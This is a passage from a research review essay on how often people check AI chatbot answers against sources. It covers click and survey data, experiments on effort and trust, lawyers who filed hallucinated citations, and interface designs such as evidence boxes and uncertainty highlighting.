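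Click rates can also miss checks that users make by hovering. Ouyang and Narechania found that on all nine systems, students hovered over references more often than they clicked them. If hovering brings up a card with the sentence about Saturday hours, the user can check the claim without opening the page. Adding such a card could therefore lower the click rate while raising the checking rate.

People can use a link to catch an error only if they open it. If they open links in wrong summaries at the average rate, they can catch at most about 1% of wrong summaries this way. Wrong summaries may look odd and attract more clicks, but even at five times the average rate, the limit would be about 5%.

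### Doubts that users raise in the chat

Chat transcripts show what users wrote after reading an answer, but not what they clicked. Biswas and Lin used two public collections of English-language conversations. ShareChat holds conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had made public, and WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations from people who had opted in to sharing them. The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message and had a language model sort the resulting 489,283 pairs. In 368,644 of them, the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation, and the user's reply engaged with it.

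The model sorted each of those replies into one of three groups: accepting the answer by carrying on, asking for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), or disputing the answer by asserting an error or proposing something else. Biswas and Lin call the second group "checking", but "questioning" is clearer here because the group covers only questions to the assistant. Such questions often provide little independent check on the answer.

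Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers. This percentage has a very different base from the 1% click rate. Every answer in the sample received a reply, so the sample leaves out everyone who read an answer and left. It also leaves out replies that didn't engage with a checkable claim, and including them lowers the share to about 22%. Some disputes are also not about facts. For example, a user may reject a suggested restaurant and propose another even if nothing in the answer is false.

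Doubt was unevenly spread across conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed about 71% of answers or more. These conversations were more common when the opening request was for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when it was for writing (5.2%). Users who had just questioned one answer questioned the next 21.9% of the time, compared with 8.2% after accepting one. To see whether one doubt led to another, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. Most of the difference remained, so it mainly reflects that some conversations contain more questioning throughout.

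It is harder to tell what the answers gave users to check. The researchers searched them for wording that appeals to an outside authority, such as "research suggests", and found it in 31.9%. Only 1.33% contained a web address. The word search was crude. When a person reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers, only 67% were real appeals to authority. Correcting for that lowers the share to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with a web address. Answers that appealed to authority were hardly more likely than others to contain an address.

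The 1.33% almost certainly understates what users saw on their screens. All nine systems that Ouyang and Narechania examined, including the four in ShareChat, placed references within the answer. Yet only 0.5% of the Perplexity answers in the collection contain a web address. Perplexity's exported conversations keep sources in separate fields, which are sometimes empty, and the ChatGPT and Gemini exports have no equivalent fields. Of the Perplexity answers with wording that looked like a citation, 39.8% had no source anywhere in the record. Saved transcripts often mention evidence without preserving it, so we can't tell from them how often a user had nothing to click.

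Users were more likely to push back on an answer when a web address survived in it. Biswas and Lin report relative risk ratios of 1.73 for questioning and 1.86 for disputing, after adjusting for topic, answer length, position in the conversation and platform. These ratios compare how many users question or dispute an answer, for each user who accepts it, with and without an address. For example, if 15 users question an answer without an address and 25 dispute it for every 100 who accept it, then with an address about 26 would question it and 47 would dispute it. The share who do either would rise from 29% to 42%. Answers that suggested checking, for instance by consulting a primary source, had ratios of 1.23 for questioning and 1.24 for disputing, which would raise the share in the same example from 29% to about 33%.

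These associations don't show that adding a link makes people more critical. A user who has been demanding sources is more likely both to receive a link and to keep demanding sources. A broken link could prompt a complaint, which would count as a dispute. An assistant may suggest checking mostly when its answer is shaky. Biswas and Lin make no causal claim. The association with web addresses was also weaker in conversations that began as a search for information, the kind closest to the question about the clinic. The ratios there were 1.25 and 1.23, and the data were compatible with no association.

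The transcripts also don't show checks that go well. A user who opens a link, finds that it supports the answer and moves on is counted as accepting, just like a user who never looked. A user who finds a mismatch is counted as disputing if they complain, but isn't in the sample if they silently go elsewhere. The sorting also adds some error. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "questioning" labels, 92% of its "disputing" labels and 81% of its "accepting" labels. Nobody has measured how many questions and disputes the model missed. The researchers didn't test whether the answers were right, so the 28.7% can't be used as the checking rate for wrong answers.

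### What people say they do

People describe themselves as much more careful than they appear in the click data. In Warren and colleagues' May 2025 survey of 1,000 people, 94.7% said they verified AI answers some but not all of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. Respondents rated how often they used each of seven methods, from looking things up online to talking to a friend, on a scale from "never" to "always". The 94.7% therefore probably includes people who rarely do more than mention an answer to someone.

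On average, respondents to the same survey agreed slightly with two statements that are hard to reconcile. On a five-point scale of agreement, the average was 3.41 for "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.12 for not checking unless an answer "seems obviously false". Since 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous month, inexperience with errors doesn't explain these lukewarm responses.

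The figures are lower when people are asked how often they click links. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. Just over half had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. Of those, 33% said they always or often click the links in such answers, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

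In Reuters Institute's 2026 data, 42% of people who used chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original news source, according to Press Gazette. That share ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Of all respondents, only 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot, compared with 19% for search engines. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news.

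The research firm Ipsos asked people in the UK what they would do after seeing an AI answer. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. These are stated intentions, and the study comes from an association of publishers, which has an interest in showing that AI answers reduce visits to its members' sites. Still, the 34% is not far above the 28% of searches with an overview that led to an outside click in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The comparison is loose because their count includes clicks to all kinds of sites, including shops.

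In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often click through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The researchers suggest that people may use the links mainly to read further, which makes sense only if the answer already seems worth pursuing. They also suggest that clicking may build trust, because people who see that a source matches the answer have a reason to believe the next one. Age may contribute as well, since younger respondents were somewhat more likely both to trust the answers and to say they click. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but if the first is the main one, much of the clicking that people report is for further reading rather than checking.

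In the Ipsos study, roughly a third of users felt no need to click when they completely distrusted a source, and the same share felt no need when they completely trusted it. Reeves argues that a trusted publisher's name convinces people that the answer is sound. This pattern differs from the Reuters Institute's result, but both can be true because Ipsos asked about trust in the source and the Reuters Institute asked about trust in the AI answer. Someone who generally follows links from AI answers could still skip a newspaper's article because they trust the newspaper.

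### Why surveys and click records disagree

The Reuters Institute describes its figures on clicking as broadly in line with web-tracking data, but this overstates the match. Suppose that people who say "always" or "often" click on half the answers they see, people who say "sometimes" click on one in ten, and everyone else never clicks. People would then click on about 20% of answers. To match the 1% in Pew Research Center's data, "often" would have to mean about one answer in fifty and "sometimes" one in a hundred. Even to match the 9% for all links on the page, "often" would have to mean about one in five.

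Some of the gap probably comes from poor memory and a wish to look careful. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the Reuters Institute's annual news survey, says in the institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people may not remember well what they do and may give answers they consider socially desirable.

But part of the gap could exist even if people remember and report their habits accurately. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people with ordinary Google averaged 98 searches in two weeks, or seven a day. Someone who searched that often and opened one source a day might fairly say that they often click through, even though they would do so on only 14% of their searches.

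Surveys also count people, while click records count visits, which gives heavy users more weight. If one person makes 10 searches and clicks on 5, and another makes 190 and also clicks on 5, their average click rate is about 26%, but only 5% of their combined searches lead to a click. If frequent searchers click on a smaller share of their searches, a survey will show a higher click rate than a log, even when every survey answer is accurate.

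The searches people remember may differ from those that make up most of a browsing log. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% said that important or high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check. Many Reuters Institute respondents also said they verify answers about health or politics, and one said they "went back and checked the responses from another source". Someone who checks a drug dose but not a film's running time may think of the dose when surveyed about how often they verify answers. A month of browsing data includes both searches, and if they checked the dose by typing in another site's address, neither search shows a click.

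## Why do people leave an easy check undone?

Someone who checks a drug dose but not a film's running time may be weighing the effort of checking against the harm a mistake could do. Someone else might check both, or neither, out of habit. Making checks easier should lead more people to check if effort is what puts them off, but if checking is mostly a habit, a one-tap link may mainly save time for people who would have checked anyway.

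### Skipping a check as a choice

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested the effort explanation with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and the participant accepted it or chose another. The suggestion was wrong 20% of the time, which made the AI about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route the AI had supposedly taken. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, that route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could catch the error. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

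In the first experiment, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. Without a highlighted route, they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones, as the effort explanation predicts. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on small mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, but it reduced overreliance on large ones. The researchers also expected a reduction on medium mazes but found no clear one, and they suggest that those mazes were not hard enough. That may be right, but without a separate measure of how hard a maze needs to be, almost any failed prediction could be explained the same way.

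The second experiment made the route harder to follow by giving it to a new group of 170 people as written directions beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on). On medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who had seen the highlighted route, and they did no better than people who had seen no route. The written and highlighted routes contained the same information, so the extra work of reading the directions seems to have cancelled their benefit. The comparison is a little weaker than a fully randomised one because the highlighted-route group came from the first experiment.

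A small exploratory experiment made errors more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, but each person saw only three wrong suggestions, or about 45 judgments in total. Designers would also struggle to copy this, since a system that could detect exactly where its answer went wrong could usually correct it.

In the fourth experiment, which changed the benefit of checking, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct answer on half of their mazes and 50 cents on the other half. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. This is the clearest support for the effort explanation, because the same people did the same kind of maze with the same AI and only the reward changed. However, few products can increase a user's stakes fiftyfold. By the decision rule used for the clinic, a check on an answer with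 a 20% chance of error was worth at most 10 cents with the high bonus and 0.2 cents with the low one. At the study's base pay of $12 an hour, those amounts equal 30 seconds and about half a second of work.

Money can't have been the only benefit people weighed. In the first three experiments, a correct answer earned no bonus, but a highlighted route still helped people reject wrong suggestions on large mazes. Some participants said they enjoyed the puzzles.

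The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up to avoid effort. The researchers offered 76 people a choice between a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and a maze with the suggestion and a route for fewer credits, starting at 50. The lower offer changed after each choice, and after five choices it settled near the point where the person had no preference. People gave up about 19 more credits (just under 2 cents) for a highlighted route than for written directions on medium mazes, and about 17 more for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on a small one. But the highlighted route had not clearly reduced overreliance on medium mazes in the first experiment, so people may have given up credits to finish sooner rather than to catch more errors.

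Together, the experiments show that effort and reward affect how many errors people accept, at least in this setting. Unlike a modern chatbot, the AI wrote no persuasive prose, and everything needed to test its suggestion was already on the screen. The results also don't measure how often people checked, because someone who ignored the route counts the same as someone who followed it and missed the wall.

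### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions each, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A real chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 appeared beside each question with its answer and links to sources. It was right for three questions and wrong for the other three, but participants did not know this. A button under the chatbot opened Google results for the question, and a browser extension logged the pages that participants visited.

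For every one of the six questions, 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page, not counting chatbots or AI summaries. Another 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. If AI pages are included, 62% to 64% of people opened a page for any given question. That is far higher than the click rates on Google's AI Overviews, but these people were being paid, had just installed a tracker and had a search button in front of them.

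Hardly anyone used the links in the chatbot's answer. They made up about 1% of the ordinary pages people opened, or roughly 20 visits across 1,194 answers.

People were no more likely to open an ordinary page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, but they were more likely to open one when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Of the factors the researchers measured, trust mattered most. People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside sources and sent more follow-up messages to the chatbot itself, which is not a very independent check. Trust and the other measured factors left some of the variation in opening ordinary pages unexplained, and in the researchers' statistical model, differences between people account for about 90% of that remainder.

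This is weaker evidence for habit than it looks, because the experiment gave people little reason to vary whether they checked. Every question offered the same 10p reward and the same search button, so someone who weighed effort against benefit would probably make the same decision all six times. At the study's pay of £12.50 an hour, checking a question was worth about 14 seconds to someone who thought the chatbot was wrong half the time, but less than a third of a second to someone who thought it was wrong one time in a hundred. Trust is a belief about the chance of error, so its effect fits the effort explanation as well as the habit one. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the stakes or the effort of checking for the same person, as the maze bonus did.

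Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the task. People who checked could discover that many of the answers were wrong, which may have lowered their trust. Low trust could therefore be partly a result of checking rather than a cause of it.

Despite this checking, people were not very accurate. The researchers' models imply that, on a typical question with the standard chatbot, people chose the right option about 70% of the time when the chatbot was right and about a quarter of the time when it was wrong. Guessing among the four options would also be right a quarter of the time. People accepted the chatbot's wrong answers a little over a third of the time, so many who rejected them must have picked another wrong option. About half the participants had a "warm" chatbot, which gave the same answers with emojis and enthusiastic phrases. Warmth had no clear effect on how often people checked,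 but it raised the implied acceptance of wrong answers to about half.

### Does asking a second AI help?

People who opened more AI pages, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, gave more correct answers. The number of ordinary pages they opened made no difference. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking with another AI tool can be an alternative to web search.

Their data only weakly support that advice. Participants who generally consulted other AI tools did better than those who didn't, but individual participants did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. People who seek a second AI answer may simply be more patient or better at judging what they read, and the researchers can't rule this out because they didn't assign anyone to use a second AI.

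The benefit was also clear only when the chatbot was right. In those cases a second AI could help mostly by agreeing with it, which would reassure a doubtful user and reduce underreliance. When the chatbot was wrong, and a check could have caught the error, the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. The extension logged addresses but not content, so nobody knows how often the second AI repeated the first one's mistake.

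Web search did poorly partly because of the questions. Yazan and colleagues chose topics on which sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answer they picked the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela higher. A quick search could therefore confirm the error, which is much less likely when checking a clinic's opening hours.

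### What people say prompts them to check

People's own accounts partly support both explanations. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) ran a written survey with mostly open questions, which 192 people completed, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland. Of those who used AI chatbots, 38% said they always verify the answers, 51% that they do so selectively and 11% that they never do.

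A quarter of respondents said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering the likely consequences of an error. One was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they knew too little to judge the answer themselves and when it seemed illogical. This is close to using the decision rule without the arithmetic. The same person relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases. Others described a more fixed attitude. One had thought ChatGPT was "reputable", and another assumed that its information came from valid Google sources.

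Some of these accounts are unreliable. Ryser and colleagues found respondents who said they always verify but also accepted AI-written summaries without question. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 115 of the 199 participants said they checked only under certain conditions, but only 54 varied in whether they opened ordinary pages. The numbers aren't fully comparable, because participants could also check with an AI tool. Still, people may think they decide case by case when they mostly do the same thing each time.

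Respondents in both studies also said they go by gut feeling and check when an answer sounds wrong. This takes no effort, but it works well only if wrong answers usually sound wrong. In the experiment, people opened pages about equally often for right and wrong answers, so whatever prompted them to look did not help them pick out the errors. The questions were unusually tricky, though, and intuition may work better on more obvious mistakes.

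### What happens when errors are rare

One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents rated their trust in ChatGPT at 90–95% because they usually got very good answers. Judging a tool by its past answers is sensible, but people who don't check an answer often never find out that it was wrong. They can then count the error as another success, so skipping checks can become a habit.

The clinic example shows roughly how quickly this could happen. Suppose a user starts with no idea how reliable an assistant is and uses a standard rule to estimate the chance of an error as 1/(n + 2) after n apparently correct answers. The ten-minute search stops being worth the effort after about 20 such answers, while the 20-second look at the hours page stays worthwhile until about 650. Real users don't calculate like this, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between them.

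Psychologists have studied a similar problem in aircraft cockpits. They call the poor monitoring that can set in when people rely on an automated system *automation complacency*. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and sometimes failed. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer failures if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures well whether or not the reliability varied. Someone reading an AI answer while getting ready to leave the house is more like the people who had several tasks.

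People who do check can also miss errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool, in a task modelled on luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people stopped searching too soon. If the same thing happens with AI answers, people will check a more accurate model less often and miss a larger share of its errors when they do check.

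A more accurate model can let fewer errors through even if people miss a larger share of them. If the image-search figures applied to AI answers, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of errors missed from 16% to 30%, but uncaught errors would fall from 1.6% of all answers to 0.3%. Even if people stopped checking altogether, only 1% of answers would be uncaught errors. A higher miss rate can more easily cancel a small improvement. If the error rate fell from 10% to 8% and the share missed rose from 16% to 20%, uncaught errors would stay at 1.6% of answers.

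These figures come from people who had to inspect every image, so they are only a rough guide to how users behave when they can skip a check. We can also apply them only if the stakes stay the same. After a year of good answers about opening hours, a user may start asking about drug doses, where one missed error does more harm than many wrong closing times.

### Lawyers and the cases that don't exist

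Court cases in which filings cited invented decisions test both explanations outside the laboratory. The best-known, *Mata v. Avianca*, ended in sanctions in June 2023. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such cases, lists ten fabricated decisions in the lawyers' filings. One of the lawyers had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was.

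Willison (2025) had expected the publicity to make other lawyers more careful. By late May 2025, the database held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. By 23 November 2026, the total had reached 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, who may not know where to look up a case, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

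A US lawyer can easily check a citation. Hicks describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that opens the case behind a citation, and a version for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record. The penalties for false citations can be severe. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer's false citations led a judge to end the case and order him to pay nearly $39,000. Another judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

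Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes a minute to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $100. If the penalty is $39,000, the check is worth doing when the chance that skipping it leads to the penalty is more than about one in 390. For a $10,000 penalty, the threshold is one in 100.

A lawyer would skip such a check to save effort only if they thought the danger was very small. Some may believe that the tool doesn't invent cases, and others may expect that nobody will notice an invented one. Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database, told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". His count is small next to all the filings that courts receive, but it can't show what share of lawyers check. It includes only invented material that came to light in a court decision, so it leaves out every lawyer who checked and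 removed a false citation in time.

This explanation fits less well for lawyers who have just been caught, because they can no longer think the danger is remote. In *ai hallucinations*, Masnick describes lawyers for the US National Center on Sexual Exploitation who cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more, which drew a rebuke in June 2026. Habit is a more natural explanation here than a fresh weighing of risk against effort, though each lawyer may also have assumed that a colleague had checked the citations.

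Effort better explains another failed correction. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. The cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed the remaining errors. To find those, he had to read the decisions, which takes much longer than removing quotation marks.

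Scientists also skip an even easier check, looking up a DOI, which takes seconds. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. These were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams, but were spread thinly over many papers. This suggests that many authors skip the check at least occasionally, rather than that a few habitual non-checkers cause most of the problem. Scientists also run less risk than lawyers do, because preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references.

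The number of court cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth when Robert's article appeared in late November. He largely credits better AI models and tools. The decline could also come from lawyers being more careful, or from judges and opponents who have stopped looking for invented cases. Reduced use of AI is an unlikely cause, at least among junior staff. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

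Better models still make mistakes that a lookup would miss. Hicks's examples are citing a real case for a point it does not make and citing a decision that a later court has set aside. A lawyer can catch the first mistake only by reading the case carefully, and may need a paid service that tracks whether decisions still stand to catch the second.

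## What gets more people to check?

A designer can try to get more people to check by putting the evidence closer to the claim, marking the part of an answer that is most likely to be wrong, or making the user do something before accepting the answer. Researchers have tested all three, using different measures. Opening a source, running a search and asking again about a doubtful figure all count as checks here. Moving the cursor over a citation may or may not be a check. A high rating for "easy to verify" doesn't count, because it is only an opinion.

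### Putting the evidence on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put the evidence one click away and counted how many people looked at it. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking sites. One was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two boxes on the same screen to see the documents behind the verdict. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

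Of the 208 people, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. People clicked far less in earlier experiments with ordinary links. In one that Warren and colleagues cite, participants opened at least one source 22–28% of the time. The comparable figure for the boxes is at least 64%, since that share of people opened both documents every time.

The boxes may be only part of the reason participants read the documents, because nobody in the new experiment got ordinary links instead. Participants also had to make a decision about every claim, and the documents were the best thing on the screen to base it on. In trial sessions, people had often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the verdict. They also left out the publishers' names. Someone who sees a link to a health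 service may accept a claim because of the name alone, but these participants had to read the text to learn anything from it.

One comparison within the experiment is firmer because the researchers randomly assigned who got a written explanation from the AI. Among people who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those given an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those given an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so they seem to have replaced some of the reading for about a quarter of participants. People accepted 36% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, differences small enough to be chance. A designer who wants people to open the clinic's hours page should still be wary of summarising that page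 beside the link.

Showing part of a source can have a similar effect. He and Liu had 372 people write short essays with an AI's help, using one of four layouts that gave the same title, site name and extract for each source. On average, people opened a source to read it 4.5 times when the list of sources stayed folded until they clicked it, 2.6 times with a sidebar, 2.2 times with a list under the answer and 1.2 times with hover cards. Total reading time was 69 seconds with the folded list and 23 seconds with the cards. People with hover cards may have checked the extract and not needed to click. But the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether people who stopped at the card would have missed any.

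Hover counts in the same data may overstate how often people checked sources. People with the folded list hovered over the citation markers 18 times on average, and people with hover cards did so 17 times, even though only the second group could open cards by hovering. Participants could cite a source by dragging its marker into the essay, so many of these hovers probably happened while they were moving the cursor to do something else.

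This affects how to interpret the sixfold rise in hovers reported in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 26 professionals, such as journalists, film-makers and game writers, developed climate stories, working for 20 minutes with each of two versions of an AI assistant. Both versions quoted from a library of 162 documents and followed each quotation with a numbered badge that opened the source document. The second version also underlined quotations in green, yellow or red to show how closely they matched the source, and clicking a quotation opened the document at that passage. It also had a 3D map of the library, but only six people clicked on anything in it.

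Hovers rose from 3.5 per person with the first version to 21.4 with the second. Nearly 95% of the hovers in the second version were on the coloured underlines, which the first version did not have. Hovers on the badges fell to about 1.2 per person. Much of the increase therefore comes from adding a new hover target beneath text people were already reading.

Opening a document is a better measure, and the change was modest. People opened 1.8 documents on average with the first version and 2.6 with the second, and the number who opened any rose from 11 to 17. With 26 people, a difference in document views this large could easily be chance (p = 0.26), though the paper's abstract presents it as a result. Visits of less than 30 seconds rose more clearly, from 0.35 to 1.3 per person. A good deep link should produce more of these short visits, because a user who lands on the right passage can look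 at it and return to work.

Participants trusted the second version more (5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.6) but found it only slightly easier to verify (5.4 compared with 5.2, a difference that could also be due to chance). Xu and colleagues call this a "verification paradox" and suggest that people were checking sources without thinking of it as verification. A simpler explanation is that people hovered much more often without doing much more checking.

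### Marking the doubtful part

The warning colours in that study were usually right. The system compared the words of each quotation with the source and underlined close matches in green, partial matches in yellow and weak matches in red. Only 84 of the 1,340 quotations were underlined in yellow or red, and the researchers read these and found that 79 were wrong. The model had invented 37, credited 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. In a comparison of 18 participants, each low-confidence underline drew 3.2 hovers on average and each high-confidence one drew 0.9. The study did not measure whether people then removed the bad quotations. A claim underlined in green could also be false, since the colour showed only that the document contained the words.

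The best evidence that a mark can prompt a check comes from a car-buying task. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to pick the SUV with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool that gave no links. For one vehicle, the AI tended to wrongly report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On the question about that vehicle, 93% of people using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI. The wrong figure was oddly small for a large SUV, but nobody who saw it asked a follow-up question about it.

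In the second experiment, all 120 people used an AI tool, and some of its answers had coloured measurements. A red mark meant the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less when writing it. On the question with the error, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red marks alone, and 58% with red marks plus green marks on the other measurements.

Query logs show that some participants put the whole comparison into their first query and so got a complete answer at once. When that answer was wrong, 2 of 19 people without colours (11%) asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 15 of 31 people with colours (48%). On the previous question, which the tool had answered correctly, the rates were 11% and 21%. The colours led to some unnecessary checks, but they increased checking mostly when there was an error to find. The groups were small and the wrong answer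 always came last, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The setting also favoured the marks. Spatharioti and colleagues chose a vehicle on which the model was both wrong and unsure, so the red mark usually appeared on the error. They also gave the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one on that question, so asking again was a reliable check. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake. Still, the experiment shows that many people will act on a mark when it picks out a single number and they can query that number in a few seconds.

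Marks were less helpful on harder questions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with two possible answers. Each came with a response from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and half of the responses were wrong. Before deciding, people could open the links in the response or use a Google search panel beside it. The researchers divided them into four groups of 48:

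- One group saw the plain response.
- Another also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole response.
- Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with an uncertainty percentage for each step.
- The last group saw words shaded in red, with darker shading where the model had been less sure of its choice of word.

People who saw the diagram checked less. They opened a link for 32% of responses, compared with 56% in the plain group, and ran a search for 25%, compared with 34%. The bar and the shaded words made no clear difference to either rate. People in the diagram group were, however, more likely to open a link when the response was wrong than when it was right, at rates the paper's text gives as 20.4% and 11.8%.

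A design can reduce checking overall and still get people to check more wrong answers. Suppose people check 50 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones. If a mark changes those numbers to 10 and 60, total checks fall from 100 to 70, but people check ten more wrong answers. Checking a right answer can't catch an error, so the rate on wrong answers matters more than the total.

The diagram fails that test for links. If people who saw it opened links for 20.4% of wrong responses, the plain group would have done worse only if its own rate was lower still. Since its overall rate was 56%, people in it would then have had to open links for more than 90% of right responses, which is hard to believe. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because 11.8% and 20.4% can't average out to the diagram group's overall 32%. Its table of results gives different figures, which fit the overall rates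 better:

| What people saw | Links, right responses | Links, wrong responses | Searches, right responses | Searches, wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain response | 39.3 | 85.1 | 26.5 | 33.2 |
| One bar | 47.5 | 66.7 | 21.7 | 33.3 |
| Diagram of steps | 20.2 | 36.6 | 14.8 | 31.6 |
| Shaded words | 37.6 | 60.8 | 35.4 | 37.2 |

The paper labels these figures as percentages, but the margin of error around 85.1 extends above 100, so the link figures may be clicks per 100 responses. On these figures, people who saw the diagram opened links on wrong responses less than half as often as people who saw the plain response. They were also no better at checking wrong responses rather than right ones. They opened links about 1.8 times as often on wrong responses as on right ones, compared with about 2.2 times in the plain group.

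The search figures are more encouraging because, with the diagram, people mostly skipped searches that could not have caught an error. Searches fell from 26.5 to 14.8 per 100 right responses but only from 33.2 to 31.6 per 100 wrong ones. Searching is also the better check to keep, since it is more independent than following a link the model supplied.

None of this made people more accurate. Every group accepted between 52% and 57% of the wrong responses, about as many as if they had tossed a coin. The questions were too hard for many participants to settle even with a search. One participant described checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

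Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant in that group skipped the checks because the tool had already summarised the key information. People may have used the written explanations in the fact-checking experiment the same way, since both designs gave them more AI-written material to judge and reduced how often they opened sources. The diagram differed from the other displays in much more than where it marked uncertainty, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the marks or the extra structure reduced checking.

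Shading individual words was meant to show doubt, but it raised the share of responses that people agreed with from 67% to 73%. The unshaded words may have looked safe to trust, though the researchers did not test this. Some participants used the shading to decide what to look up, and others found it distracting.

People may like a mark that doesn't lead them to check anything. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which a total of 208 IBM employees rated AI answers with parts coloured from red to green according to how well they matched a source. The first answer was about Beyoncé's films, and roughly half of it was wrong. In both experiments, participants' favourite version was the one that coloured every phrase. It raised their trust in the AI from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. They also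 rated the answer easier to validate in the first experiment (4.7 compared with 4.3). In the second, colouring every phrase made no clear difference to that rating, and putting a score on every word lowered it from 4.8 to 3.6.

An earlier paper, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), reports that numbered references and highlighted source passages also raised trust ratings. These findings are all opinions about pictures of an interface. Nobody had to find an error or decide whether to act on an answer. The researchers had also set up the colours using text they knew to be correct, whereas some of the colours would be wrong in a live product.

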